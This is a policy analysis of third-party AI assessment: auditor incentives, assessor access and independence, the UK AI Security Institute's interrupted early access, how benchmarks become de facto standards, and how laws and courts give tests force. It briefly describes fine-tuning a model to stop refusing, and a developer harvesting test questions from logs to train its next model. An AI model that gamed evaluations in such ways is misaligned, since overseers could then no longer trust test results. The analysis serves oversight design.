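Random checks deter cheating best when each auditor files many reports. If an inspector checks one report in five, an auditor who falsifies a single report has an 80% chance of escaping a check, while one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so each auditor would file few reports, and someone would have to repeat the main tests in nearly every audit to deter cheating.

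New York's bias audits are the closest match to the Gujarat case, because a second auditor can easily recalculate an impact ratio. The city could assign auditors at random to half of the employers and see whether the published ratios fell. Better reports might not lead to better hiring tools, however, because Gujarat's plants faced severe penalties for high readings, while Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors.

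### What each kind of access can support

An assessor also needs enough access to support the claim in the report. Suppose an assessor who can only send queries is testing whether a model could help someone make a poison, and the model refuses all 3,000 different requests. By the 3/n bound, similar requests would succeed less than about 0.1% of the time. But the assessor could not tell whether the model cannot help or can help but refuses.

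To find out what a thief could get from a stolen model, an assessor needs either access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or permission to train a copy to stop refusing. The assessor can use internal documents for a different purpose, to check whether the company did what it reported.

| Access | A claim it can support | Why the claim might still mislead |
|---|---|---|
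| Queries only | This version refused 3,000 requests for help with poisons | The company may change the model or its filters |
| Internal documents and interviews | The company ran the tests it reported and fixed the failures before release | The company may have withheld some records |
| Model internals | The model gave no useful help even after the assessor trained it to stop refusing | A more skilled team might draw out more |

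Deeper technical access is not always more useful. An assessor of the mental-health chatbot would probably learn more from the parents' complaints than from the model's internals, and could have complete access to the model without knowing whether staff answer those complaints.

Leading developers have promised outside evaluators more access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A developer could partly answer both questions by stating in advance which claims it wants the evaluator to check, what the evaluator may see and who decides what to publish.

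### Seventeen days without early access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it needs their permission to test new models before release. Leading developers have given it this access, though it has no legal power to make them do so.

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time.

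On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

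The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two press reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 several weeks before the first report. Independence from the developers was not enough for AISI, because a foreign government could interrupt its work with a request.

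An assessor that needs a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying it, like an auditor who wants to keep a client. None of these news reports suggests that AISI softened its findings. Some groups avoid the problem by relying less on official access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Such a group can criticise developers more freely, although it may have to wait until a model is released to test it.

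### Qualifications and the assurance market

An assessor with full independence and access still has to be competent. Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and who should certify an assessor's competence.

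The practitioners interviewed were also divided about standards. Some wanted standards to make the scope of an assessment clearer and more consistent, while others found that they restrict what an assessor looks at. The interviews are good evidence of where practitioners disagree, but they can't show whether certified assessors catch more problems.

Groves and colleagues cite earlier work on professional certification, including *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper by Raji and others. They propose certifying assessors in separate tracks, because someone who can assess a bank's credit model may know little about social media. This seems better than a general certificate, which might encourage buyers to trust an assessor outside her field.

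Groves and colleagues also advise the industry, where no law requires assurance, to explain how assurance helps clients win customers and revenue, as well as how it supports accountability. This advice is harder to reconcile with the evidence from Gujarat, because clients who buy assurance to increase sales will want favorable findings, which could strengthen assessors' incentive to be lenient. They call for strong professional norms too, which would help, but Gujarat's auditors changed their reports when their pay and supervision changed.

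The British government hopes that assurance will become a large industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that the market's annual contribution will grow by about 30% a year to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption.

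Third-party firms are still a small part of this market. The department lists their main problems as uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. The £11 million fund it has created for new assurance technologies addresses innovation most directly, but firms can't use better tools on systems that developers won't let them examine.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service could then recognise the firms that meet them, and government departments could hire from that list. This would make it easier to find a competent assessor, but a company could still choose the most lenient firm on the list.

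### Secrecy, security and cost

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add expertise and provide independent methods. It says they complement developers' own assessments "where appropriate", and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose. These conditions are sensible, but if a developer alone decides what is appropriate, it can always find a reason to refuse an outside assessment.

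Security is a serious concern because every extra person with access to a model's internals is another way the model could be stolen. Developers' own security may not be good enough either. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This is a reason to limit the number of copies, but also to let outsiders inspect developers' security.

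A developer can protect its secrets and its models by having assessors work on its computers, where they can test a model's internals and take away the results without copying the model. The developer might then learn the test questions from its logs and train the next model to answer them, so its agreement with the assessors should restrict who can read the logs.

The think tank interface argues that third-party assessment is a minor expense for the few developers that spend millions or billions on training. A $500,000 assessment would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million model. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds products on a large developer's model usually has to accept the developer's terms or go without the model. If 200 start-ups each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $4 million in total without any of them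 seeing its internals.

### Changing who chooses, pays and publishes

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires independent assessments in some situations, but describes the current system as unsustainable.

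The Federation of American Scientists proposes a central clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding and to protect assessors' independence. It could copy the Gujarat trial. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign each model an accredited assessor at a fixed fee. A second team would repeat the main tests. Developers should not control the clearinghouse's board, or they would regain the influence that the common fund was meant to remove.

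The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several other arrangements that policymakers and companies have proposed. Each would leave the assessor in a different position:

- Private organisations could certify models against set claims or requirements. If developers choose among competing certifiers, leniency could again win business.
- A single independent body could do all the testing. Developers could not shop around, but a mistake in its methods would affect every result.
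- A government body could approve systems before release. It could demand access by law, although political pressure might influence its decisions.
- Assessors could work inside AI companies. They would see more than visitors do, but might come to share their hosts' outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

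The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It thinks New York's hiring law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow certificate could do more damage if a law also shielded its holder from lawsuits. The maker of the mental-health chatbot might then pass a test of privacy controls and use the certificate to defeat a lawsuit over dangerous advice.

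Some of the most independent assessors have no agreement with the developer. A university researcher who tries to provoke harmful replies from an AI product may break its terms of use, and the company could close her account or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as leaving customers' data alone and reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it. The rules would need a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which the researcher could publish whether or not the company had fixed the flaw.

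## How a test becomes a standard without formal adoption

A researcher who tests a chatbot without the developer's permission will probably pick a test that other people already use, because if she writes her own, readers will have no other scores to compare with hers. Her results then give the next researcher another reason to pick the same test. Tests can spread widely this way without any committee approving them.

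### How a test spreads

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which checks whether a language model writes hateful or toxic text. The model completes a set of sentence openings, and an online service called Perspective API scores the results. Branford and Kraft describe this method as the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, despite its biases and other flaws. Larger evaluation suites include it, so anyone who runs one of those suites uses it, whether or not they would have chosen it. Perspective API is due to close. Evaluators will then need another scorer, and the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

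Free code makes a test easier to adopt, since an evaluator might need weeks to write and check a new test but only an afternoon to download an existing one. In July 2026, public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published a guide for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The guide advises evaluators to begin with a survey of public benchmarks and notes that evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many of them installed. Evaluators will probably shortlist those benchmarks more often than others.

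Evaluators also need to compare their results with other people's. NAAIMES suggests checking whether others have reported scores on a benchmark, because these help validate and interpret a new score. This is good advice for each evaluator, but it favours whichever benchmark came first. Leaderboards strengthen the effect. According to Branford and Kraft, the developer at the top gains praise, downloads, citations and trust, and few people will notice who leads on an obscure test.

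A test score can become an expected entry in the report that a developer publishes with a new model. If four rivals list their results on a test and a fifth leaves it out, readers may suspect that the fifth did badly. To avoid that suspicion, a developer may run a test it considers poor. Buyers' questionnaires can have a similar effect. If a bank asks its chatbot suppliers for a particular safety score and other banks copy the question, a supplier with that score can send them all the same answer, while one that used a better but unfamiliar test has to explain it every time.

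Public institutes can spread a test further by using it, since developers and buyers can cite the institute's choice to justify their own. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they have technical expertise, government status and the ability to bring people together. The same qualities can give weight to an informal practice before any standards body considers it.

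### Why a mediocre test can persist

The more people use a test, the more comparisons each new score allows. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep a worse test in use after a better one appears. Suppose eleven developers all report scores on an old test, and each developer's benefit from a test is:

benefit = quality of the test + number of other developers using it − cost of switching

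Say the old test has a quality of 3, the better test has a quality of 8, and switching costs 2. A developer deciding what to do would compare these figures:

| | Stay with the old test | Switch to the better test |
|---|---|---|
| No other developer has switched | 3 + 10 = 13 | 8 + 0 − 2 = 6 |
| Four others have switched | 3 + 6 = 9 | 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 |
| All ten others have switched | 3 + 0 = 3 | 8 + 10 − 2 = 16 |

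If all eleven developers switched to the new test together, each would get 16 instead of 13. But a developer that switches alone drops to 6, so nobody wants to go first. Economists call this excess inertia. Once four developers have switched, the others gain by following, but until they do, the first four get only 9 each. Those four need some reason to expect that others will follow, and a public institute or a large customer could provide one by asking for the new test.

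The figures are invented, but developers do face costs like these. A developer that changes tests has to rewrite code, rerun its older models and explain to customers why this year's scores don't match last year's. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adds commercial reasons to keep an existing benchmark. A laboratory has little incentive to drop a benchmark on which its models lead, and a change can break the continuity of a leaderboard or invalidate earlier claims. The benchmark's creators may also defend it to protect their reputations. The paper cites ImageNet, a collection of photographs, as a de facto standard that persisted partly because of its link with AlexNet, an influential early neural network.

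Lock-in, where people keep using something they would otherwise leave because switching is too hard, is weaker for benchmarks than for railway gauges or keyboards. A developer can report results from the old and new tests side by side. San Joaquin and colleagues also point out that developers don't have to train a modern model specially for each benchmark, so they can run a replacement on existing models at once. This makes switching fairly easy, but only while the older models are still available.

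Lock-in should therefore be strongest where a single test takes months of expert work, or where a contract names the test. When benchmarks are automated and easy to run, the more likely problem is that developers add new ones and nobody removes the old ones.

### Retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for removing them. They list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, and say that others will emerge:

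- Scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones.
- Models have memorised the questions or answers.
- The mix of cases is unbalanced, so a model can do well by always giving the commonest answer.
- Too many of the answers or labels are wrong.
- The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it.
- The test rests on an assumption that no longer holds.
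- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The study found errors in 57% of the virology questions analysed and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had errors. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.

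The proposed procedure is to assess the benchmark, report the decision with its reasons, and notify the people who use it. A benchmark's maintainers could correct the virology questions and release a new version of MMLU, which San Joaquin and colleagues call partial deprecation. Full deprecation would usually apply only to a benchmark whose task or assumptions are out of date. If the creators have abandoned the benchmark, a government agency, an industry group or a public-interest group could make the decision, subject to appeal.

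For example, they suggest that the EU's AI Office keep lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Developers that sell models in the EU would then have to update their documents by a deadline.

A public list would help solve the coordination problem, because every developer would have the same reason to move at the same time. But San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds for their criteria, which they compare to case law. A developer that leads on an old benchmark could argue for a long time about whether 6% is too many errors. Whoever keeps the list would also have some power over which models look best, so the appeals process matters. The paper illustrates its reports with partly fictional cases and does not test the procedure on real users.

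### How Inspect spread

AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024 as open-source code that anyone may use and change, so it can spread as a shared tool without formal approval. In a post that October on its approach to evaluations, AISI listed the software among its early achievements, along with tests of four language models from major companies.

An evaluator gives Inspect a dataset of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. Inspect then queries the model, handles errors and records what happened. An evaluator who has tested one model can run the same test on another with little extra work, and a second evaluator can reuse the questions with a different scorer. NAAIMES recommends such software because it reduces programming errors compared with writing everything from scratch and makes results easier to repeat.

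According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. The developers of COMPL-AI, the test suite based on the EU AI Act, rebuilt it on Inspect. Users have also extended the code, and each benchmark they add makes Inspect more useful to the next evaluator.

In 2026, AISI published an Engineering Playbook that explains the rest of its evaluation software. AISI invites researchers to adopt individual components and suggests that organisations use the whole five-layer design as a model for their own platforms.

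Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the established standard for public bodies, non-profits, assurance firms and AI laboratories if the government keeps supporting it. New assurance firms would save money, and AISI would keep some influence over the field even if developers stopped giving it early access to their models. British firms would have an advantage because they could work with the team that maintains the software and hire people who already know it. Other governments may see that advantage as a reason to support their own tools.

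Inspect partly meets the criterion for a de facto standard used so far. Many parties use it, and people who did not run the tests rely on the results. But there is little sign that evaluators who use other software have to explain why. NAAIMES names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot only as examples. An evaluator who left Inspect would have to rewrite her tests, which is a real obstacle to switching, but she would not depend on one supplier, because she could keep using a copy of the old code if AISI made a change she disliked.

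### A shared tool, a shared test and a shared threshold

Two evaluators may use the same tool, Inspect, to run very different tests. If they are testing a chatbot that gives medical advice, one might ask it 500 exam questions while the other has it talk to 200 simulated patients. A high score on the exam questions would be weak evidence that the chatbot will do well with the simulated patients.

Two evaluators who use the same 500 questions share a test, but their scores could still differ because one might let the model reason for longer, or give it five attempts at each question and count the best. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record such settings. It advises them to use the same scoring rules whenever they compare models, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than it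 is.

Even with identical settings and a score of 88%, the two evaluators may disagree about whether to recommend the chatbot, because one hospital might require 85% and another 90%. Using the same software does not give them a shared threshold.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published frontier AI safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its first version, from August 2024, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. Testing against such thresholds is therefore common, but each company writes its own policy, so two companies could get the same test result and make different release decisions.

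### Whether AI has de facto standards

Abdu and Jacobs doubt that today's evaluations are agreed on widely enough to function like standards. New benchmarks appear constantly, and there is little consensus on which one suits which purpose, so a developer can choose the ones that make its model look good. Branford and Kraft, however, write that many benchmarks have already become de facto standards, and San Joaquin and colleagues say that some outdated benchmarks have too.

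These views can be reconciled, because a huge number of tests can exist while only a few get noticed. In the review of safety benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues cite, developers had used only 12 of 102 to evaluate the leading models. Twelve is few enough for some to become well known, but it still gives a developer plenty of choice.

Applying the criterion to particular practices gives mixed results:

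| Practice | Do many parties use it? | Do others rely on the results? | Does a departure need explaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, for image classifiers | Yes | Yes, among researchers | Yes, among researchers |
| RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API | Yes | Probably, through larger suites | Unclear |
| Inspect | Yes | Yes, though they rely on the tests more than the tool | Little sign of it |
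| Capability thresholds in company policies | Yes, twelve companies | Yes, for decisions about safeguards | More for having none than for the level chosen |
| AILuminate safety grades | MLCommons has graded many models | Little evidence about buyers | Little sign of it |

AI has de facto standards, but mostly inside particular communities. A researcher who publishes a defence for image classifiers is expected to test it against AutoAttack, whereas a company that sells a customer-service chatbot can choose among several safety suites or write its own. Agreement is more common on tools than on tests, and least common on thresholds. The conventional 8/255 bound for image classifiers is an exception, but it limits the size of an attack and does not set a passing score.

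Abdu and Jacobs note that voluntary standards can become ineffective when too many compete. A buyer who receives three suppliers' scores on three different tests can't compare them and may ignore all three.

### The institutes' best-practice guide

Some organisations are now deliberately trying to turn practice into standards, and the NAAIMES guide is one of the more developed attempts. NAAIMES, a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, met researchers and companies in San Diego in 2025 to build consensus on good evaluation practice. It finished the guide around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which industry leaders and civil society groups also attended, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

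The guide asks evaluators to decide why they are testing a model, define what they want to measure, and explain how the chosen benchmark measures it. They should then design the procedure, try it on a small scale, run it in full and look for faults. They should also check automated judges against human ones and keep complete logs, including the judges' logs.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a model does well, which inflates the score if they do this on the same questions they report. NAAIMES therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for exploration, roughly 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

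Dividing the benchmark makes the final score more trustworthy but less precise. An evaluator might keep 125 of a benchmark's 500 questions for the final run. If the model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for all 500. Two models five points apart could easily be equally good. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each part matters more than the part's share of the total.

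The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to get around a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, and it sets no thresholds. Someone worried about an agent leaking a company's files will find only part of what they need. NAAIMES says that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, and its members plan to work on agents next.

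Starting with the easiest tests is reasonable, since new evaluators will probably run those first, but it could also make those tests more dominant. The guide warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. If automated tests have official guidance and interviews or long trials do not, a cautious evaluator has another reason to choose the automated test.

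The guide is not a formal standard. Its recommendations use "should", and it builds on NIST guidance that it cites in draft form. It could still become a de facto standard if clients began to ask evaluators whether they had followed it.

### The plans of AISI and OpenAI

AISI set out a further plan on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. AISI wants to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not seek to impose requirements.

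This order makes sense for technical methods, because developers know things about their own systems that a committee would take years to learn. But AISI needs developers' goodwill for early access, so it may find it hard to promote a practice they dislike.

OpenAI had made its own proposal three weeks earlier, on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company wants the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the work would build on the existing national institutes and run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. The standards would cover three areas:

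- measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors, and how much research already happens autonomously inside a company
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person
- classifying and reporting incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, and that developers, independent experts and academics should all have a say. The standards would not be licences or a condition of release, and each government would decide whether to put them into law.

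Common severity levels would be useful even without legal force, because one company may now call an incident "serious" that another would call "minor". Measurements of automated research are harder to trust because only the developers have the data, so outsiders would need access to company records to check the figures.

The developers are also working on a less public route to a standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one overseeing brokers and investment firms in the United States. In another statement, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary standards effort with other laboratories "with or without government support". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offered a starting point for shared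 safety standards.

If the largest developers agree on a test, it could spread quickly because other developers will want comparable scores. In the example of the eleven developers, three adopting a test together would almost be enough to get the rest to adopt it. The first proposal may therefore have a lasting influence, even if the companies invite comments on it later.

### Borrowed authority

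Abdu and Jacobs object to governing AI through evaluations mainly because the evaluation often comes before any agreed standard and then takes its place. In other technical fields, people use evaluations to check whether something meets a standard that others have already debated and agreed on. A laboratory that tests bicycle helmets, for instance, can look up how hard an impact the helmet must withstand. If an AI company writes 1,000 questions and calls the result a safety score, its choice of questions defines "safety" without anyone else having a say.

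They call this confusion of evaluations with standards the "standards metaphor", and they describe three ways in which it lends evaluations authority:

- People think of standards as neutral and stable, so a score looks objective.
- Experts write standards, so a company that writes an evaluation looks like an expert on its subject, which might be elections or child safety.
- Standards apply everywhere, so people assume that an evaluation works equally well for every group.

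Standards bodies earned trust partly through their procedures. ISO has formal votes, rules for balanced representation and a process for handling opposing views. A company can publish a benchmark without any of these, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that most evaluations come out this way, with little attention to conflicts of interest.

The evidence comes mainly from the language of companies and governments. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work centres on evaluations. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, calls them "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". These examples show that people talk about evaluations as if they were standards, but they are weaker evidence that this talk changed any policymaker's decisions.

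In one of the examples, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs see this as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving technical experts, many of whom work in industry, at the centre. The testimony may have had that effect, but it also has a more generous reading, since even legislators who wanted strict rules immediately would have needed tests that worked.

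Branford and Kraft reach a similar conclusion by considering which developers and users benchmarks disadvantage. Building a competitive model is increasingly expensive, so the rewards for topping a benchmark go mostly to well-funded laboratories. They also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A developer that improved its model's knowledge of Kenyan history would barely raise its score on such a benchmark, even if the change helped Kenyan users a lot.

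The philosopher Iris Marion Young described how a system can harm people even when everyone in it behaves defensibly. A researcher who picks a familiar test to get comparable scores does nothing wrong, nor does a developer who tunes a model to do well on it, but together they make it harder for anyone to get credit for a different kind of progress. This fits the economics of lock-in well. The argument that this effect amounts to oppression depends on Young's theory, but a reader can reject that word and still accept that small laboratories and neglected users have little influence over the tests.

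Benchmark quality is a further worry. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half defined their subject in a contested way or not at all, and nearly half came with no evidence or reasoning to show that they measured what they were supposed to.

### Slow committees and untried methods

Defenders of informal standards reply that formal bodies are too slow for a developer that needs to test a model it plans to release next month. ISO and IEC usually take about three years to produce a standard, and the EU's standards for its AI Act are late. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adds that the existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose AI and that their publishers update them less regularly than companies update their own safety frameworks.

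This is a good reason to use informal tests in the meantime, but it does not justify leaving other people out. In far less than three years, an institute could publish a draft benchmark, invite comments for 60 days and explain its decisions.

A second reply is that companies also have a lot of influence over formal standards, which Abdu and Jacobs accept. Since around the 1980s, small groups of private firms have written many standards, working faster by consulting fewer people. Large companies have sometimes supported complicated standards because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them, and companies have long used standards in their marketing.

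Formal approval therefore does not guarantee that a test serves the public, which is why Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. Still, an outsider who objects to a draft ISO standard has a procedure to use, while someone who objects to a company's benchmark can write a critical paper but has no assurance that people will read it.

The most persuasive reply is that people have to try a method before they can sensibly make it a standard. If a committee had set a standard test for language models in 2021, today's models would probably pass it easily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how developers test for dangerous abilities, describes itself as a snapshot of current practice because the science is changing fast. Early use also reveals faults that nobody predicted, such as the errors in MMLU's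 answer key.

This argument is much stronger for methods than for thresholds. Testers can learn from experience that an automated judge misses sarcasm or that 125 questions are too few, but not how many harmful replies are acceptable. A provisional threshold can also become permanent without anyone reconsidering it, as may have happened with China's unexplained 90% pass mark.

Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to ensure that standards are agreed before evaluations are written, and that the public interest is represented in writing both. Applying that order strictly to technical methods would be a mistake, because committees would have to approve tests that nobody had tried. The order is much more reasonable for definitions and thresholds. Engineers could develop a test for demeaning replies before its method is standardized, while the people affected by such replies help decide what counts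 as demeaning and how much of it a company may accept.

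## How laws, contracts and insurers give tests force

A developer that skips a widely used test may only face awkward questions from customers. Once a law, contract or insurance policy depends on the test, the developer can lose a lawsuit or its insurance cover by skipping it. However, few AI laws name a test. Most require something "appropriate" or "reasonable", and others must decide what that means for a particular system.

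### The presumption of conformity

Under EU product law, the legislature writes a general requirement, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that fills in the details. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

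The standard is still voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to prove that the method satisfies the law. The EU AI Act adds a further incentive for some biometric systems, because only providers that have applied harmonised standards may assess their own systems, and others must have an outside body do it.

### The state of the art and safe harbours

A law can also refer to the "state of the art". The European Commission notes in its request for AI standards that companies must apply the AI Act's requirements in light of a system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This lets requirements tighten as methods improve, without a new law. It can also turn a common research practice into something close to a duty. If a company tested its road-sign software with an attack much weaker than AutoAttack, a regulator could fairly ask whether that was state of the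 art. The company could fairly reply that AutoAttack doesn't cover stickers on signs.

A safe harbour is more definite, because the law names a framework and protects companies that follow it. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Texas has had a narrower version for AI in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

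State lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary AI risk framework as a baseline for their own rules, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The framework describes how to manage risk but sets no pass marks, so a safe harbour based on it protects a company that follows a careful process even if its system makes many mistakes.

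### Industry custom and the T.J. Hooper

In a US negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. What others in the same business usually do is evidence of what care is reasonable, so a de facto standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it.

The classic case on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York lost two of the barges in a gale. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers. Their owner could point out that only one tug line supplied radios to its crews, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

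Suppose most makers of companion chatbots check single replies for encouragement of self-harm. If a user dies, a maker that skipped this check will struggle to explain why. Running the check gives a maker useful evidence of care, but the maker could still lose a lawsuit if an affordable test of long conversations existed and the whole industry ignored it.

The family would also have to show that the better test would have made a difference. In the tug case, the court found that captains who heard the forecast would have sought shelter. A company might argue that even the longer test would have missed the fault. Custom is also hard to prove because many developers still use different sets of tests.

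### Accuracy, from the AI Act to a metric

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its high-risk list includes systems that monitor students for cheating during exams. A company that sells webcam proctoring software therefore needs a metric and a threshold.

The EU AI Act doesn't set the metrics or thresholds, so the provider has to define ones that suit the system's purpose before testing. Its instructions for users must then state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", as quoted in Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*. An inspector can check some of this with a yes or no, such as whether the provider has evidence of security tests. Deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use takes judgement, as *Article 15*, a breakdown of the requirement by the German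 research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, points out.

The choice of metric makes a large difference. Suppose the software monitors 10,000 exams, and students cheat in 100 of them. It flags 80 of the cheats and 200 honest students:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all exams judged correctly) | (80 + 9,700) / 10,000 | 97.8% |
| Recall (share of cheats flagged) | 80 / 100 | 80% |
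| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80 / 280 | 29% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 2 × 0.29 × 0.80 / (0.29 + 0.80) | 0.42 |

The provider could truthfully declare that its software is 97.8% accurate, even though five of every seven students it flags are innocent and a tool that flagged no one would be 99% accurate.

*What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, suggests that providers start with the system's intended purpose, then identify the foreseeable harm and the kind of error that causes it, and only then choose a metric and threshold. False accusations are an obvious harm here, so the instructions should state the system's precision. The newsletter adds that authorities can test a system against whatever metric its provider declares, which gives even a self-chosen metric some legal weight.

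### Where the trail stops

Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's choice, but work on the one for accuracy has barely begun. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, dates a combined European draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to 15 May 2025. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, pointed readers to that draft in its non-binding accuracy guide and in its robustness guide.

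By July 2026, prEN 18229-2 was the number of a different draft, on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. DIN lists a new project on accuracy alone, EN 18229-4, and one on robustness, EN 18229-5. Both have a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The committee can presumably reuse some of its earlier work.

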